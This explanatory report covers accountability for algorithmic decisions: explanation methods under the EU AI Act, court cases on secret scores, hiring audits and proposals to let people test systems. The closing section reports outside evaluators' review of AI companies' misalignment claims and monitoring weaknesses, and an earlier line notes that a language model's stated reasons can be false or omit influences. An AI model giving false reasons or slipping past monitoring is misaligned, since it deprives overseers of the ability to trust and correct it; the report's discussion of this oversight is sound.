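| Saliency map | Weak | Rarely relevant | Useful for finding faults |
| A language model's stated reasons | Readable, but possibly false | Readable, but possibly false | Insufficient without other tests |

An interpretable model is the easiest to defend. The Court of Justice rejected the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" as an explanation, but the lender's rule of 40 plus income minus debt isn't complex. If the lender set out the rule with the applicant's own figures and the pass mark, she would see the procedure, her data and what would have changed the result. A lender with a long formula would need to add a plain summary.

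Counterfactuals fit the Court of Justice's suggestion best, and anyone who can run the model can check them. If the lender claims that 10 less debt would have been enough, an authority can test that by entering the lower figure. But "10 less debt" doesn't tell the applicant that the model also used her income, so a lender would also need to list the data it used. Counterfactuals fit Regulation B poorly because they don't show whether income or debt was the principal reason, since a change of 10 in either would have been enough for approval.

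SHAP has the opposite strengths. It gives every input a number, so it can show which data counted. For a formula that adds up separate factors, it reproduces the calculation in the American commentary. In a more complicated model the inputs interact, so no factor has a separate score to compare with an average. SHAP still ranks the inputs, but it can rank an irrelevant one first, so the lender has to show that the ranking reflects the real reasons. Shapley values also don't reliably show how a change in the applicant's data would affect the result, which the Court of Justice suggested CK might be told.

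LIME is harder to use under a rule about what a company "actually applied", because its random sampling can produce different reasons for the same applicant on different runs. A lender could reduce this variation by taking more samples, but would still have to check LIME's approximation against the model for each refusal.

A language model's written reasons may look best to an applicant, because they can state a standard and apply it to her. They are also the riskiest to send, because they can omit an influence, such as her religion, that both European and American law would require the lender to disclose.

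For Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act, the choice of explanation method may matter less than whether the provider tests it on people who do the job, using files with known errors. Such a test, which the Act doesn't specify, would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a chart in the instructions.

### An attempt to score the methods

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to make this kind of comparison systematic. They collected 30 surveys covering more than 100 explanation methods and kept the ten methods that appeared in at least ten surveys. A legal expert on the team then translated the AI Act's articles into properties an explanation should have.

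For Article 86, they treated four properties as mandatory. The explanation must include only inputs that influence the output (no false positives), include all of those inputs (no false negatives), stay stable when the case changes slightly, and be short. They treated resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement.

Each method received a mark from 1 to 5 for each property, which they divided by 5. They grouped the properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and calculated a weighted average for each group:

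group score = Σ (λ × mark) ÷ Σ λ

λ is the legal weight of a property, which is 1 if the property is mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partial. For example, Anchors, a method that looks for a short if-then rule under which the output nearly always stays the same, got 1 out of 5 for stability (weight 1) and 3 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation (weight 0.5). Its robustness score is therefore (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 0.33. The final score is the plain average of the group scores, but a method scores zero overall if it can't explain an individual decision after the fact.

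Their marks give these results for Article 86 (DiCE is a method that generates several different counterfactuals):

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11, with 0.76.

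The formula is clear, but the ranking depends on the marks, which are expert judgments. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT propose a first set, then reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not report a similar check for the marks.

Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP a perfect score for faithfulness, the most important of their marks. The score is for exact Shapley values, and they accept that approximate versions can be less faithful. But Marques-Silva and Huang found that even exact values can rank irrelevant inputs first, which looks like a false positive. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that an attribution of zero doesn't prove that an input has no effect, which looks like a false negative. Ranking an irrelevant input first is a problem under Article 86, even if that input influences the model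 in other cases, because the article gives a right to an explanation of the decision about one person.

If SHAP received 3 out of 5 for both faithfulness properties, its overall score would fall from 0.80 to (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. Reasonable experts could therefore use the same formula and recommend different methods.

The ranking also fits poorly with CK's case. The Court of Justice suggested something like a counterfactual, but DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, scores well below SHAP, mainly because it may return different ones each time it runs. This is a drawback if a lender can pick whichever it prefers, but less of one if the lender sends several, since each can be true and an authority can check them all.

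Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove legal compliance and are meaningful only for comparing the methods they assessed. An engineer could use the scores to shortlist methods, but a lender would be misusing SHAP's score of 0.80 if it cited that score to a regulator as evidence that its explanations were lawful.

### Reasons from a public authority

Public authorities often have to meet a further standard, because their decisions must have a basis in law. In England, the leading case on this is *South Buckinghamshire District Council v Porter*, a 2004 planning case. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that reasons must be intelligible and adequate. The reasons must show what the authority concluded on the main points in dispute and how it resolved any issue of law or fact.

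Suppose the benefits office that refused a disability claim because of a weekly art class had used a scoring model, and sent the claimant a chart showing that the class lowered her score more than anything else. Even if the chart were perfectly faithful to the model, it wouldn't show what the legal test for being able to work is, whether the office accepted her doctor's evidence, or why taking an art class means she meets the test.

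An official who understood the rule would have to write the reasons, because even a more accurate attribution wouldn't supply them. If the claimant appealed, the chart could still be useful evidence of how heavily the office had relied on the art class.

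## What accountability needs besides an explanation

Suppose the benefits office gave the woman with the art class a full set of reasons: the rule, the medical evidence it accepted and why the class counted against her. If she had stopped attending months ago, she would know from those reasons what to dispute. But she would also need evidence that she had stopped, and someone who was willing to consider it and able to change the decision. Whoever oversees the office would also need evidence about its other claimants.

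### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that people who study accountability have confused explaining a decision with letting someone contest it. Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- **Opacity.** The person gets no reason at all.
- **Explanation without evidence.** A lender tells an applicant that her credit history is insufficient, but she can't check its figures or compare herself with other applicants.
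- **Evidence without a forum.** A platform tells a user when it removed a post but offers no appeal.
- **A forum without standards.** Reviewers hear appeals but can decide them however they like.
- **Standards without remedies.** A credit bureau admits an error and leaves the record as it was.

Explanation methods address the first failure. The last three correspond to the forum, standard and remedy in the earlier accountability checklist. Stewart focuses on the second failure and tries to measure how much it matters.

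### What happened in 168 cases

Stewart collected 168 court cases and regulatory actions from 2012 to 2025 about algorithms in areas such as hiring, housing, credit, policing and public benefits. Stewart classed access to evidence as "full" if the challengers obtained the system's inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or comparable cases, and as "partial" if they had only outputs or overall patterns. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

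| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without it won 1 of 11. The one win without access was in California, where the unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts after public outcry and political pressure.

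The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference to whether challenges succeeded. Among challengers with access to evidence, 34 of the 36 who received a detailed explanation succeeded, as did 33 of the 35 who received none. All four challengers who received a detailed explanation but had no access to evidence lost.

These figures are weak evidence that access makes people win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. People with strong cases may also be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Stewart acknowledges all this and calls the findings diagnostic, not causal.

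Stewart's classification of the cases adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. A case could therefore count as having access partly because it was strong. Stewart also classified every case alone. When Stewart reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, the access ratings matched 94% of the time. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but another person might have classified the cases differently.

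The totals don't match either. One table has 11 resolved cases without access and another has 13. The appendix lists 94 successes out of 101 cases with access and 1 out of 14 without. Stewart describes three failed cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as having had access to evidence, but the appendix records that they had none. The appendix also seems to count one audit in New York twice. It counts CK's Austrian credit case as a success with full access, although she went to court because the company wouldn't give her the information.

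All six suits that failed despite full access were against online platforms. Stewart says they failed because Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, blocked them regardless of the evidence. Stewart is right that evidence can't help if the law doesn't recognise the claim. But courts dismissed several of these suits before plaintiffs would normally see a company's internal documents, so "full access" seems to overstate what the plaintiffs had.

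The large gap between cases with and without access appears in every version of the totals, but the finding about explanations is much less secure because it depends on so few cases. The study also includes only people who had already brought a challenge. An explanation may matter most before that, by showing someone that there is something to challenge, and this study couldn't detect such an effect.

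### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes giving people a right to test the system that decided against them. The applicant would choose which changes to test, whereas in a counterfactual explanation the organisation chooses which change to describe. After a refusal she would have 30 days to request access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her application. For each one she would see the score, a confidence interval and her percentile, but nothing about the model's internal workings.

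The organisation would have to run these tests on the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, there would be a presumption in her favour. Any of four results would give her grounds for appeal:

- A change turns a refusal into an acceptance.
- A change moves her by more than 15 percentile points.
- She is close to the pass mark, and a change moves her by more than 5 points.
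- At least three changes affect her score in a way that fits a known pattern of discrimination.

The organisation would then have to justify the difference to whoever heard the appeal.

In Stewart's example, a hiring system rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, with a score of 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She tries four changes, one at a time:

| Change to Maria's application | New score |
|---|---|
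| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name from "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| Older technologies (J2EE, SOAP) to newer ones (Spring Boot, REST) | 0.69 |

The new name wouldn't get her the job, but it is very hard to see how an employer could justify scoring her 0.16 higher for it. The other results are easier to defend. Someone who knows newer technologies has different skills, so an employer could have a good reason to score her differently. If Maria changes only her graduation year, her application still lists 25 years of experience, and the system may be reacting to the contradiction. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes shouldn't matter, and leaves the decision to the person who hears the appeal.

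The loan applicant's test would be simpler. She could enter her real debt and show that the lender's wrong figure had caused her rejection, but only if she had already seen that figure.

Fifty tests of one application can reveal only fairly large effects. Arcuschin and colleagues needed thousands of loan applications to establish that a language model favoured minority religions by 3.7 percentage points. An applicant who tested the effect of her own religion might see no change, or a change due only to random variation.

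One objection is that applicants would use the tests to game the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible decisions of a typical system with 10 to 50 inputs. This is less reassuring for simple models, because anyone who knew that the lender's formula was a weighted sum could work it out from three scores. But that would harm the lender only if it needed to keep the formula secret or applicants could fake their figures, and an applicant who responds by paying off debt is hardly cheating. Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests for fraud detection and national security, where the risk is greater.

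Stewart also points to fair housing testing in the United States. Since 1968, testers have submitted pairs of applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race, and the gaming that critics predicted never happened. This is a useful precedent, but trained professionals do the testing, and Stewart recognises that most people would need similar help. The proposal therefore includes standard sets of tests, plain-language reports and publicly funded testing services.

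Companies could cheat more effectively than applicants. A company might make its system ignore names and graduation years during tests but not in real decisions, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators, records of any difference between test and live processing, and penalties.

Stewart expects the cost to be a single-digit percentage of the cost of deploying a system. Stewart bases this estimate on existing rights that few people use. For example, Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, or about 4 for every 100 consumers with active credit, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. The true cost won't be known until someone builds such a system, and it could be considerably higher, because keeping every old version of a model in working order is different from correcting a record.

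### Two secret scores in court

American courts had already faced the problem of explanation without evidence in two cases. In one, a score contributed to a man's prison sentence, and in the other, a score put teachers' jobs at risk. In both cases a private company treated the calculation as a trade secret, but the courts reached very different conclusions.

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The COMPAS risk assessment in his sentencing report rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. His sentences totaled 11 years, six of them in confinement.

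Loomis argued that he couldn't check the COMPAS scores because Northpointe, the developer, wouldn't reveal how it weighed the factors. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he had seen everything the judge saw, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could have corrected any wrong answers. It also accepted the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS.

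Being able to check the inputs is valuable, and the loan applicant with the incorrect debt figure needed that. But Loomis couldn't find out whether Northpointe had calculated his scores correctly or how much the arrests counted. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, but the court still concluded that using it made the scores more accurate.

The court also barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for a sentence. Sentencing reports had to warn judges that the method is secret, that some studies raise concerns about racial disparities, and that nobody had yet validated the scores for Wisconsin's population. These warnings may make a judge more careful, but they don't enable a defendant to test a score.

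In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". Stewart attributes the phrase to the court and applies it to the secrecy of COMPAS. When the justices asked how COMPAS worked, the lawyers on both sides had few answers, and the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. The court was therefore judging a score it couldn't question effectively. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

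A month earlier, teachers in Houston had won a ruling against a secret score used to evaluate them. Their school district used EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reports that the Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

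The Houston school district gave teachers a general description of the method, instructions for reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that this was not enough. It relied on an earlier appeals court ruling about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the urine samples had been destroyed. The appeals court held that the controllers had a right "to test on their own behalf", and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute.

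The Houston teachers couldn't do the equivalent. Even their expert, who had far more access to the underlying code than any teacher, failed to reproduce the scores. The district didn't check them either. It also wouldn't promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everybody, which could change other teachers' scores. An explanation of which students had lowered a teacher's score might have helped her spot one she had never taught, but it couldn't have shown that SAS had calculated the score correctly.

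The court let SAS keep its trade secrets. It said that when a public agency bases such important decisions on a secret algorithm that denies people due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. This is a sensible answer to the objection that accountability would force companies to publish their models, because a public authority can choose a different system.

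The ruling was still a limited victory for the teachers. The court let their claim about unfair procedure go to trial, but rejected their claims that the scores were irrational, too vague and a denial of equal treatment. It said governments may use "blunt tools". The teachers therefore had a right to check the calculation, but the scores did not have to measure teaching well.

The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

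The results differed partly because Houston had made low scores an official ground for not renewing a contract, while Loomis's judge said that COMPAS had made no difference. That distinction gives organisations an incentive to describe a score as one factor among many, whatever its real influence. Both cases also relied on constitutional duties that bind governments, so someone refused a loan by a private lender would need a statute that gave her similar rights against it.

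### Records, assessments and proofs

Institutions can oversee a system without waiting for someone to sue. They have several tools for doing so, and each answers a different question.

A **decision log** records the data the system received in each case, the version of the model, the score, and whether an employee changed the result. The loan applicant's log would show a debt of 20. It might also show that the officer approved the refusal within seconds. If the lender has kept the old model, an investigator can use the log to rerun the decision. But the log doesn't show whether what the lender recorded was true. The lender could also alter the log or fail to keep it, which is why Stewart wants organisations to keep logs for three years and to face an adverse presumption if evidence is missing.

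**Documentation** records what a developer or deployer says about a system's purpose, data and limits. A forum can hold them to these statements, but documentation can't prove that the statements are true or that anyone follows them. Loomis's sentencing report stated that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence", but the prosecution still told the judge that the scores were factors in determining the right sentence.

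A public register of AI systems also can't reveal systems that nobody reports. City & State (2026) describes a state comptroller's report on New York City, which relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully, or only that they are using more AI.

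An **impact assessment** is a study, usually done before a system goes into use, of whom the system could harm and how the organisation will prevent this. It can show that officials knew about a risk and what they decided to do about it, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know. It can't show how the system will perform in practice. Its force also depends on whether anyone can stop the project. If no one can, officials may treat the assessment as little more than a form to fill in after they have made their decision. Kenya's High Court used that kind of power in 2021, when it required a data protection impact assessment and legal safeguards before the government introduced a national digital identity system.

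**Cryptographic proof** can show that an organisation applied one fixed rule to everyone, even if the rule is secret. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Accountable Algorithms*. For a lender, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its rule. This works like a sealed envelope: it reveals nothing about the rule, but the lender can't later swap in a different one.
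2. The lender applies the rule to an applicant's data and tells her the result.
3. It also gives her a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets her verify a statement without learning the secret behind it.

In symbols, let R be the rule, r a random number that helps to hide it, and c the published commitment. If x is the applicant's data and y is her result, the lender proves that it knows some R and r for which

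c = commit(R, r) and y = R(x)

The applicant can then be confident that the lender didn't raise the pass mark just for her. A feature attribution can't show this. But the proof would also work for a rule that rejected every woman, or for a score based on the wrong debt, so someone still has to inspect the rule and check the data.

A proof like this could have met part of the Houston teachers' complaint without exposing SAS's secrets. The teachers could have verified that SAS had used the same program for everyone, but not that the program was free of errors or that the test scores were accurate. These proofs also take much more computation than the decision itself, so they suit a scoring formula better than a large language model.

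### What happened when a city required audits

An outcome audit compares how a system treats different groups. It can reveal a disparity without any explanation of the model, but it doesn't show why the disparity exists. Stewart notes that a rejected applicant can't use an overall disparity of 3% to contest her own rejection.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring and promotion tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences in results by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

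*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main measure, the impact ratio, with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies use, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this employer just passes.

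Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose 20 more applicants, all women whom the tool rejected, didn't state their sex (these figures are invented). The women's true selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or about 0.33, and their ratio would be 0.67. An audit that left these applicants out would still report 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after allowing for missing data, the ratios for many of the audited tools could fall below four-fifths.

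Researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and had found 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old results would have disappeared if the researchers hadn't saved them.

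For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The researchers call this "null compliance".

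Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. An audit that shows a disparity could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the fine. The researchers calculate that the fine is at most $547,500 a year. The published audits may therefore make the industry look fairer than it is. Gerchick and colleagues report that in the 13 different audits from the students' study, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

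Enforcement was weak as well. The law did not let the city department in charge investigate on its own initiative, so it had to rely on complaints, and the researchers knew of none at the time. The law gave job seekers no right to sue. It also set no pass mark, so an employer could publish a terrible ratio and comply fully, although other discrimination laws still applied. Stewart's list includes a 2025 audit by the state comptroller that found gaps in enforcement.

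The law let researchers compare 116 audits that employers might never have published otherwise, and identify what was missing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive and a standard format, which would make later audits easier to find and compare. But an archive wouldn't show which employers the law covers. Someone with access to employers' hiring records would have to check that.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

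AI companies' claims about the safety of their own models raise the same problem, because the companies hold most of the evidence. In late 2026, two of them gave outside evaluators much closer access.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

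METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its justification. The difference matters because the main reason for believing that the risk was low may not hold as models become more capable. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Someone who read only the public report couldn't have discovered this.

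That same month, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with four organisations. The terms differ:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
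| What they can examine | Much of what an employee can | Matters within an agreed scope |
| Who can publish | METR, and Anthropic can't veto its reports | Each organisation, independently |
| Who can redact | Anthropic, narrowly | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Other limits | Other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish | OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Power to impose consequences | None for METR | None for the four organisations |

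These arrangements go well beyond a company's own explanation of its models, because evaluators who work inside a company can ask follow-up questions, look for evidence it didn't volunteer and publish conclusions it dislikes. They might also be able to check what the company says it has learned from its interpretability tools. The right to redact is a weakness, since readers can't judge whether a missing passage was really confidential. A delay could also matter a great deal if the company released a model before the report came out.

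Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but the two are more alike in access than in authority. A bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish its criticism and hope someone acts on it. The companies also agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, so they may be able to end or narrow them.

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). An evaluator's report could give the Commission grounds to investigate, and the Commission might then need to see the passages that the company had removed.
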